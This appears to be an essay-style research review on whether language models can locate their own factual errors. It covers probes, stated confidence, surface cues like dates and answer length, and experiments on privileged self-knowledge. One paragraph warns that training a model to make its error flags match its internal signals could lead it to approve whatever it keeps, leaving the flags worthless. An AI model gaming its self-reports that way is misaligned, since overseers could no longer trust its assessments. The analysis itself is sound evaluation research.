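The first two rows measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it detects errors. They show that Gemma had largely settled its verdict before the request to check, and that its stated confidence reflected only part of that judgement. They don't show that Gemma recognised that the wrong answers it accepted were wrong. Since the probe separates accepted errors from rejected ones so well, most of the accepted errors must have looked acceptable at the line break too.

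Better evidence of unreported doubt is that Gemma went on to change 27 percent of the wrong answers it had accepted. The probe predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the output signals. In these cases, Gemma's "Y" left out information that affected its next answer.

The last row covers the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of them successfully. Nothing in Gemma's output indicated which changes would succeed, and the probe predicted this only slightly better than chance. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer would be right, so the probe's advantage is small if that figure covers similar cases.

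The evidence from other tests is stronger. On the same trivia task, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe scored 0.679 and its output signals 0.575. On MNLI, where Gemma had to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the probe scored 0.862 and the output signals 0.512. That result covers only the "neutral" cases, the only ones in which Gemma often changed its answer. Successful revisions may also be easier to predict when there are just three possible labels. A probe trained to predict successful revisions on one task did about as well as guessing on the other, so there is no evidence of a general signal that an error is fixable.

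The researchers also tested whether Gemma uses the information at the line break. When they replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, Gemma's verdicts became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought d′ back to 0.89. Erasing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. At some later tokens, probes could read the coming verdict equally well even though restoring the hidden state there did nothing, so a probe can succeed at a place that has no influence on the model's behaviour.

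Earlier work led by Kumaran, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), found a similar pattern for stated confidence, which drew on the hidden state just after the answer. Altering the state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, didn't affect the stated confidence. This doesn't show whether the later evaluation is introspection, since an outside reader might evaluate the finished answer the same way.

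Another experiment helps explain why injected errors are easier to catch than natural ones. For 1,929 of the questions, Gemma judged its own answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o had written, all labelled as "the candidate's answer". It accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of the plausible substitutes, 11 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 percent of those from an unrelated subject. Gemma knew the right answer to most of these questions, so it could often compare a substitute with the right answer, which it could not do when its own answer was wrong.

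### Information that is present, used or reported

The philosophical paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between information that a model's internal states contain, information that affects which conclusions the model keeps, and information that its self-assessment can use. A probe tests only whether the internal states contain the information. Restoring hidden states, as Kumaran and colleagues did, tests whether the information affects behaviour, and flags show what reaches the self-assessment.

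Subtracting a recall from an AUROC gives a number with no clear meaning, because AUROC measures how well cases are ranked and recall measures the share of hazards identified. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) makes this subtraction for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe on the model separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, while the model's written answers identified 45.1 percent of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But a model that ranked every case perfectly could still have a recall of 45 percent if its threshold for reporting a hazard was high. The study also tested hazards in the material the model read, not mistakes in its own answers.

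A model's self-assessment can also be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases that matter. Agolli imagines 1,000 of an agent's conclusions that a reliable reviewer has questioned, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The agent's self-assessment is correct for 920 of them. The agent also has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't use, and the agent keeps the conclusions that this signal supports. In 101 cases, the agent keeps a conclusion that it assesses as unsound, and 57 of those conclusions are sound. If the agent deleted every conclusion it assessed as unsound, it would therefore remove more sound conclusions than unsound ones from this group.

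The numbers are invented, and Agolli notes that no study has yet measured such a signal for sound reasoning. But the example shows why an evaluator should check cases where flags and internal signals disagree, instead of relying on the overall accuracy of either. It also shows that training a model to make the two agree is risky, because the model could learn to approve whatever it keeps. The disagreement would then disappear, but the flags would be worthless.

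### Asking in more than one way

Changing the prompt can raise or lower a flag score without changing what the model knows. In Tsui's experiment, adding one word raised recovery on the word problems from 18 to 80 percent. *When to Rethink* (2026) found clear differences in self-checking among models that process images and text when only the wording of the request changed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that the value of a model's checks on its own answers depends on the prompt, the task and the model family, though it tested only a few wordings.

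The form of the reply also affects what a model reports. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to come up with an answer. The ratings predicted this no better than chance, while a probe and scores computed from the models' probabilities were informative about the same questions.

Some of these differences may arise only because some prompts make the model flag claims more readily than others. In the biography, the three wrong claims ranked first, fourth and tenth in suspicion. Three prompts could leave that ranking unchanged but lead the model to flag different numbers of claims.

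| Prompt | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flag only definite errors" | 1 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0.82 |
| "Flag likely errors" | 4 | 50% | 67% | 12% | 0.82 |
| "Flag anything doubtful" | 10 | 30% | 100% | 41% | 0.82 |

A prompt has brought out more of what the model knows only if it helps the model separate wrong claims from correct ones, so a test of "Wait" needs correct answers as well as wrong ones. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the third prompt had uncovered new knowledge if they looked only at recall, or that the model doesn't know about two of its errors if they tried only the first prompt.

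A fair test would word the prompt in several ways, present the text both as the model's own and as someone else's, and ask for both flags and ratings. Low scores on every version would be better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than one low score, though an untried prompt might still score higher. The evaluator should also choose the best prompt on one set of answers and score it on another, because the highest of several scores on the same answers is partly luck.

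## Cues of difficulty that can pass for self-knowledge

Someone who knew nothing about the model that wrote the biography could still find its mistakes by flagging every exact date, rare name and reference to a publication. Suppose claims 4 and 9 give exact dates, claims 11 and 12 mention little-known people, and claim 17 cites a journal article. This rule flags all five claims, three of which are wrong, so its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 100 percent. It would flag the same claims whichever model had written them, yet it scores higher on both measures than the model's own flags, which had a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 67 percent.

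Such rules work because some kinds of statement go wrong more often than others. In *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual collection of facts, GPT-4o got 34.2 percent of questions about dates and periods wrong, one of the highest error rates among the kinds of fact it covers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that a system for answering scholarly questions often invented parts of real references, such as the journal's name or an author. The experts who read its answers rarely noticed these errors, and one noticed only because the system had got the expert's own name wrong.

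Dates, rare names and references are surface cues, features that anyone can see in the question or the answer. If a model's flags are no better than a rule based on such cues, they aren't evidence that the model knows anything about its own errors.

### What each cue can predict

| Surface cue | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|
| Topic and difficulty of the question | Which answers are wrong |
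| Length of the answer | Which answers contain at least one error |
| Kind of detail, rarity and position | Which part of an answer is wrong |

Only the kind of detail, its rarity and its position can directly raise a score for locating errors. Topic and answer length are the same for all 20 claims in the biography, so these two cues can't rank one claim above another. They can still raise an AUROC that pools claims from many answers, as in the example of the two painters.

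A question's topic can be a strong cue of its difficulty. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found false or unsupported statements in 31.4 percent of 800 replies from real conversations, but the rate was 60 percent for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts failure. They turned each question into a list of numbers using a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much factual knowledge. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier took no input from Llama, but its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. The highest was on ParaRel, where Llama was mostly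 right in some subject areas and mostly wrong in others.

A probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.89 on ParaRel, 0.06 more than the classifier. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subject areas missing from the training data, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58. The probe's lead doubled to 0.12, which suggests that the probe did use some information specific to Llama.

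Seo and colleagues treat this lead as a measure of self-awareness, but AUROC scores aren't additive. When the topic already separates most right answers from wrong ones, a second source of information has less room to improve the score. The small encoder may also miss subtler cues in the question, in which case the lead would partly reflect those cues rather than self-awareness.

### Answer length

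An answer's length predicts whether it contains an error, even if every claim is equally reliable. If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 3 claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested answer length as an error detector on three sets of short-answer factual questions, where wrong answers tended to be longer. It compared length with established detectors, including perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens, and Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states vary between repeated answers. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were correct. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three sets.

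| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten more answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length among the ten | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

On Mistral, answer length alone did as well as Eigenscore and better than perplexity. On Llama, all three detectors did clearly better than length. Eigenscore also correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may largely be an indirect measure of length.

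The average length and the variation in length are more than surface cues. The researchers had to run the model ten more times to calculate them, so they contain information about that model's behavior that a reader of a single answer wouldn't have.

The way researchers judge correctness can also inflate the score of a detector that relies on answer length. Many earlier studies used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, and counted answers scoring below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "Vienna". In "She was born in Vienna", one of the five words matches, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.33, which counts as correct. In "She was born in the city of Vienna", one of the eight words matches, so the F1 is 0.22 and the answer counts as wrong. A detector that flags long answers would then get credit for catching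 an error in the second answer, even though that answer is correct.

For Mistral on one question set, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's labels. This is a drop of 31 percent, although the paper reports 45.9 percent because it divides by the lower figure. Some scores rose, such as perplexity for Llama on trivia, which went from 0.733 to 0.789. GPT-4o mini's labels are probably more accurate. Three people checked 200 answers, which the researchers chose so that the two methods often disagreed. Only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong were wrong, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o mini. ROUGE labels are also easy to exploit. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC on the same question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

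The length of a response can also stand in for the type of question. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six models about 856 chest X-rays and fitted a formula to predict which responses contained an error. Using length alone, the formula had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised it only to 0.858. Ranking all 15,408 responses by length gave an AUROC of 0.782. A formula based only on length would rank the responses in the same order, so the two higher figures probably come from a subset of them.

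The type of question explains much of this. Responses to requests for a diagnosis averaged about 1,900 characters, and the five models that write free text made errors in more than 96 percent of them. Responses to yes-or-no questions averaged about 300 characters and had far fewer errors. Length scored 0.789 among requests for a diagnosis, 0.645 among requests for a general description, and 0.449 among yes-or-no questions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

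Two other studies from 2026 controlled for length directly. One, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues), sorted the responses in RAGTruth into five groups by length. For Llama-2-13B, 27 percent of responses in the shortest group contained an error, compared with 85 percent in the longest. Length alone scored 0.75 across all the responses, but averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 within the groups.

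The probability of a whole response is especially prone to this problem because every extra token lowers it. Within the groups, it scored near or below 0.5 on both Llama-2 models that Agnimo and colleagues tested. But on Mistral-7B, this score and a related one stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so length can't explain their success on that model.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched right and wrong answers by word count. Length then scored between 0.50 and 0.53, while perplexity scored between 0.81 and 0.91 for four models on two question sets. This is the clearest case in which length explains almost none of perplexity's success.

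But the wrong answers contained errors that models had inserted on request, and an inserted detail can be improbable whether or not it is false. On human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584. In two tests where the models received a single retrieved passage and often answered from memory, its AUROC was 0.285 and 0.200, which means that the unsupported answers were usually the more probable ones.

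### Where errors fall within an answer

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 18,785 words and short phrases in 157 ChatGPT-written biographies as correct or wrong. Numbers were wrong 36.2 percent of the time and proper nouns 30.9 percent. Names of people were wrong only 13.4 percent of the time, probably because the prompts supplied the name of each biography's subject. Errors were also more common later in sentences, rising from 9 percent of the first six words to 25 percent of the words in the middle and 36 percent of the last six. This may be because sentences in a biography often begin with the subject and end with a specific detail.

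A rule based only on position could do fairly well on such text. Ranking the last six words of 24-word sentences as most suspicious and the first six as least suspicious would give an AUROC of about 0.64 with these error rates. Llama-3-8B's token probabilities scored 0.57 on the same biographies. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for single words and the second is for words and phrases.

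The best method that Yeh and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.78, but it has some of these patterns built in. It gives suspicion scores only to keywords, so neutral words such as "he" and "on", which the researchers had labelled correct, automatically rank lowest. It also carries suspicion forward from earlier words to later ones. Separating names and numbers from filler words would raise the AUROC even if the method couldn't tell which names were wrong. Llama-3-8B also didn't write the biographies, so the 0.78 isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

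Errors also become more common later in some longer answers. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 1,500 image captions by the model LLaVA-1.5. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 4.12 percent in the first claim to 17.92 percent in the fourth and later claims. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found a similar pattern in three models and suggests that the cause may be the growing context rather than length itself. Either way, flagging late claims would find many of the errors, just as step number outperformed stated confidence in Theron's experiment.

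Rarity is a less dependable cue. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign standard codes to medical terms and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. A code is an arbitrary number, so a model may get it wrong even when the concept is common. Evaluators therefore need to measure which cues predict errors in their own test material.

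### Choosing whether to answer or delegate

Researchers can also use statistics to separate a model's response to surface cues from its use of its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) draws on research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test. The study covered 17 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

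Each model first answered a set of questions alone to show which ones it could get right. In the game, it saw a record of 50 other questions, including which ones an invented teammate had answered correctly. For each question from the first set, it then chose whether to answer or delegate to the teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The questions came from multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

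A model that delegates the questions it would get wrong may only be recognising questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore recorded each question's topic, length and share of non-letter characters. The analysis also included human difficulty ratings for GPQA and answer type for SimpleQA. Models that supplied token probabilities also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer.

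Partial correlation measures how strongly two things are related after removing what a third thing explains. With a single surface cue, the formula is

r(partial) = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ · r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here 1 is whether the model chose to answer rather than delegate, 2 is whether it answered correctly on its own, and 3 is how easy the question looks. If 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with 3, the partial correlation between 1 and 2 controlling for 3 is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.2. How easy the question looks would then account for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

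With the effect of surface cues removed, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer was at most 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets, which accounts for at most 9 percent of the remaining variation. Many models showed a statistically reliable correlation, and newer ones generally did better, but few showed it on all four sets.

A model can be confidently wrong, so whether its answer was correct is an imperfect measure of what it could have detected. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the entropy of the model's original answers to the multiple-choice questions. The partial correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that its choices drew on something related to its own uncertainty. But surface cues often predicted the choices at least as well.

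Some of those cues misled the models. Nearly 30 percent of the features that reliably predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than either member could alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

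Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Their stated confidence generally followed surface cues more closely than their choices did, and in most cases it followed the entropy of their answers less closely. Flags and stated percentages may therefore depend more on surface cues than a model's choices do in a test where it has to act on its uncertainty.

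The result depends on how complete the list of surface cues is. Two questions with the same topic and length can differ in difficulty for reasons the recorded features don't capture, and those reasons may also affect a model's entropy. The game also concerns whole questions, so it doesn't test whether a model could delegate only the doubtful part of an answer.

### Controls for a location score

An evaluator who wants to show that a model can locate its errors, beyond what surface cues would allow, needs four controls.

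| Control | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Position-only rule | Rank parts by their place in the sentence or answer | The score reflects only where errors usually fall |
| Entity-type rule | Rank parts by how often names, dates or numbers are wrong in other answers | The score reflects only which kinds of detail are risky |
| Text-only classifier | Train a small classifier on the question and answer, without the model's probabilities or hidden states | The score reflects cues that such a classifier can learn from the text |
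| Matched comparison | Compare wrong parts only with correct parts of the same kind, rarity and position, ideally from the same answer | The score reflects differences in these features |

Suppose a biography has 40 claims. Ten contain dates, and 4 of those are wrong. Of the other 30 claims, 2 are wrong. A rule that rates every date as more likely to be wrong than any other claim gets an AUROC of 0.75. If the evaluator compares dates only with dates and other claims only with other claims, every pair is a tie and the rule gets 0.5. A model that can tell wrong dates from right ones would still score above 0.5.

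Matching has two drawbacks. The evaluator has to drop any wrong claim that has no correct counterpart, and matching more features leaves more claims without one. Matching can also hide real self-knowledge, for example when a model has learned that it is unusually bad at dates but the test compares dates only with dates.

The text-only classifier can catch combinations of cues that nobody thought to list. The evaluator should train it on the same labels as any probe it is compared with, so that both can learn the labeller's habits. It should also be small, because a large language model may know the facts and recognise a wrong date, so its accuracy could reflect that knowledge rather than the cues.

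*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares a probe with a simple text measure on HaluEval, a widely used set of true and false answers. The text measure, word overlap with the reference answer, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.96, but it fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The text measure requires the reference answer, so a reader couldn't use it to find errors, but it can show that a benchmark's wording gives away the labels. *PARALLAX* treats a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the text measure.

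Some results pass this check. On HaluBench, which contains freely written answers, two probes scored 0.91 and the text measure 0.77. On RAGTruth, however, the same two probes did no better than guessing. These scores are all for whole answers, so a score for locating mistakes within an answer would need its own version of the control.

### When cues are good enough

Using cues is arguably a legitimate way to know one's own errors, because people do it too. Seo and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who proposed in 1993 that people judge whether they know something partly by how much information comes to mind and how easily. A historian who double-checks every date is also relying on a cue, and most people would consider that good judgement. Ackerman writes that success in the delegation game, and in real tasks, requires both internal and external signals.

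But Koriat's cues depend on the person's own memory. Two people can read the same question and differ in how easily an answer comes to mind, while the question's topic and length are the same for both. A model's token probabilities resemble Koriat's cues more than a rule about dates does, because two models given the same text can produce different probabilities.

If flagging every date finds a biography's mistakes as well as asking the model does, an editor should flag every date, which takes less computation. But relying on cues is riskier when the subject or the model changes. The AUROC of the probe that Seo and colleagues trained fell by 0.18 on unfamiliar subject areas, and a rule based on one model's mistakes may fail on a newer model that makes different ones. Cues also miss errors that look ordinary, such as a false statement in plain words about a familiar subject at the start of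 an answer. A model's knowledge of its own errors would be most useful for such statements, because readers are unlikely to check them.

If simple rules can match a model's score, we can't tell from that score whether the model has self-knowledge. The model may be using the same cues as the rules, or it may know where its errors are and the cues may happen to identify the same errors.

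## Does a model have access to its errors that an observer lacks?

A model's flags can find errors better than every rule about dates and rare names while using only information that an outsider could work out. Another language model reading the biography might also flag the journal article in claim 17 as nonexistent. To show that the model that wrote the biography has privileged access to its errors, an experimenter has to compare it with an equally capable outsider that gets the same text and training examples. If the writer's own signal still finds the errors better, it must contain information that the outsider can't get from the text.

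The result depends on what counts as an observer. Seo and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's hidden states with a text encoder about 350 times smaller, and the lead they found might disappear against another model of Llama's size. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a much stricter standard, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires a model to beat any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, including asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking how its answers vary. Most experiments use an observer between these extremes, a model of similar size that can't query the model being tested.

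### From a good score to introspection

An argument from a high score to introspection needs five premises:

1. The signal separates the model's wrong claims from its correct ones.
2. Simple cues in the text can't explain the separation.
3. An equally capable outsider can't separate the claims as well.
4. The model itself uses the signal when it reports its errors.
5. The report comes from a state that represents something about the model's own processing, such as "I was guessing here".

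Faulty labels and pooled scores can make correct and incorrect answers look easier to separate than they are, and cues in the text can explain much of the remaining difference. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models write conclusions to reasoning problems and trained probes to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the probes had an AUROC of 0.818, while a classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could recognise.

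Some tests of self-knowledge expect the same answers from every model, whatever it has learned. Seo and colleagues criticise one such dataset, SelfAware, which asks models to recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" A model can score well on it with reading comprehension alone.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using partial answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. A probe scored 0.655 at recognising which ones would turn out correct, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.611, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Across all questions, the probe had a clear lead of 0.131.

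Even if a probe detects a model's errors better than any outside observer, that doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as the earlier experiments on hidden states showed. But if an outside observer does as well as the probe, the model has no privileged access to use.

### Predicting another model's mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In one version the predictor was given only the question, and in the other it was also given the answer. The table gives AUROC.

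| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, with answer | Llama's success, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models. If self-knowledge mattered most, each model would have been the better predictor of itself. When Qwen could see the answers, its lead was larger on Llama's answers (0.087) than on its own (0.054). Xiao and colleagues attribute this lead to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5 percent of the exam correctly, compared with 78.3 percent for Llama.

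When given only the question, Qwen outscored Llama by 0.031 at predicting its own success and by 0.006 at predicting Llama's. A little self-knowledge in each model would produce this pattern, but so could chance.

Training might also have hidden some self-knowledge, so the researchers tested five smaller models without that training. Qwen3-8B predicted the success of all five models best, including its own, but its AUROC was lowest for itself (0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the others). Mistral-7B scored 0.633 on its own success, and each of the other four models predicted Mistral's success better than Mistral did.

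Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own record. This shows that we can learn a lot about Qwen's mistakes from other models' mistakes, because models tend to find the same questions hard. It doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since the version trained on all eight records had about eight times as many examples.

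### Looking only where models disagree

Overlap in which questions two models get right and wrong could hide a model's privileged access to its own errors. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and each is right alone on 100. If one model knew only which questions it could answer itself, and predicted that the other would get the same ones right, its predictions would be correct 80 percent of the time.

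Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked at the questions on which models differ. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded each model's hidden states at the last token of a question, before it began to answer. For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own states, and the others used the states of the other two models and of a text-embedding model. Their "premium gap" is the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe.

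Three of the five question sets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). On the full sets, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage. Gemma's own probe did better than the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, which suggests they were more informative in general. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics questions.

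The researchers then counted only the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. All three models had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual sets, and more complex probes gave the same result. No model had an advantage on either mathematics set.

They trained every probe on the full range of questions and restricted only the test to questions where one model was right and the other wrong. If they had also trained on just those questions, a probe on Llama's states could have learned to predict Llama's success and reversed the prediction to get Gemma's result, without any information about Gemma.

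The table gives the premium gaps on disagreements. They come from a later version that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an outsider.

| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

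Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5 percent, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5 percent of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the model's own probe scored 0.034 higher, which is 6.8 percent of that distance, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. For the three smaller models, the published figures imply that a model's own probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.58 on factual disagreements. These are averages over layers, including early ones where the advantage is close to zero. At the best layers the gaps were 0.03 to 0.08, but the probes still scored below 0.6.

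The evidence for privileged access is fairly consistent, but the access is too weak to be of much use on these questions. The small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models' P(IK) scores supports the same conclusion.

Testing only on disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. The table returns to the outsider that knows only its own successes.

| Questions counted | Both right | Both wrong | Only the target right | Only the outsider right | Outsider's accuracy about the target |
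|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Disagreements | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If a probe on an outside model picks up that model's own success, this helps it predict the target model's success on the full set but misleads it on every disagreement. Part of the premium gap may therefore come from outside probes that track the outside model's success instead of the target's. The gap would still be evidence that hidden states carry information about a particular model, since states that reflected only the question would give no model a consistent advantage at predicting itself. But it may overstate a model's advantage over a neutral outsider in predicting its own success. In a balanced set, the outside model's own success would neither help nor mislead the probe.

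The result for mathematics is also limited, because the probes read the model's hidden states before it had written any of its solution and so couldn't detect a mistake made partway through. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines how hard it is, and that any model can recognise this structure. Their experiment did not test whether a model has privileged access to a mistake once it has made it.

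### Recall without truth

On factual questions, the advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew toward the end. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model is retrieving something from memory. When they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. This suggests that much of the overall signal is familiarity with the things mentioned.

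*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether it is right. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may invent "Portland" as her birthplace. A model may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned to associate him strongly with the city. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

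To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Standard detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. After training to decline such questions, the model declined 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33 percent of those that had led to associated errors.

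Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers defined the groups. But the same pattern appeared when they disrupted other parts of the computation that they had not used to sort the errors.

These findings are consistent with a small amount of privileged access. The name "Brenda Johnston" doesn't show whether Llama has learned anything about her, so a signal of failed recall could give Llama information about itself that Gemma lacks. That signal doesn't help when Llama easily recalls something false. If Llama recalled the wrong birthplace for Obama, an observer that had learned the right one would catch the error, while Llama's internal states would look much as they do when it is right.

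This limitation matters most for well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects in the study, 14 percent of answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29 percent of the mistakes. Among the least popular subjects, associated errors made up about 1 percent of the mistakes.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access concerns a model's behaviour rather than its errors. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they would write, without writing them. For instance, a model might be shown "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

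"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) trained one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. It then tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new types of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, which a difference in general ability can't explain. Even with more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

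The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without teaching it anything about the change. On prompts where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for such results. Differences between two models in their training data or in what they learn easily could make a model better at predicting itself without any introspection. Binder and colleagues tested each pair of models in both directions, but this doesn't rule out the explanation if every model learns its own habits most easily.

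This advantage also disappeared on tasks more closely related to whether a model's answers are reliable. Asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent of the time. Models also failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the name of a story's main character. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model judged claims about the other as accurately as the other judged claims about itself.

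Binder and colleagues suggest that models succeed by self-simulation, in which they internally compute the answer they would give and then read off the requested property. This could also help a model judge its own reliability, because it could report the probability of the simulated answer as its confidence. But simulation reveals only what the model would write and how probable that answer is. If the model assigns a high probability to a false birth year, simulating its answer produces the same false year.

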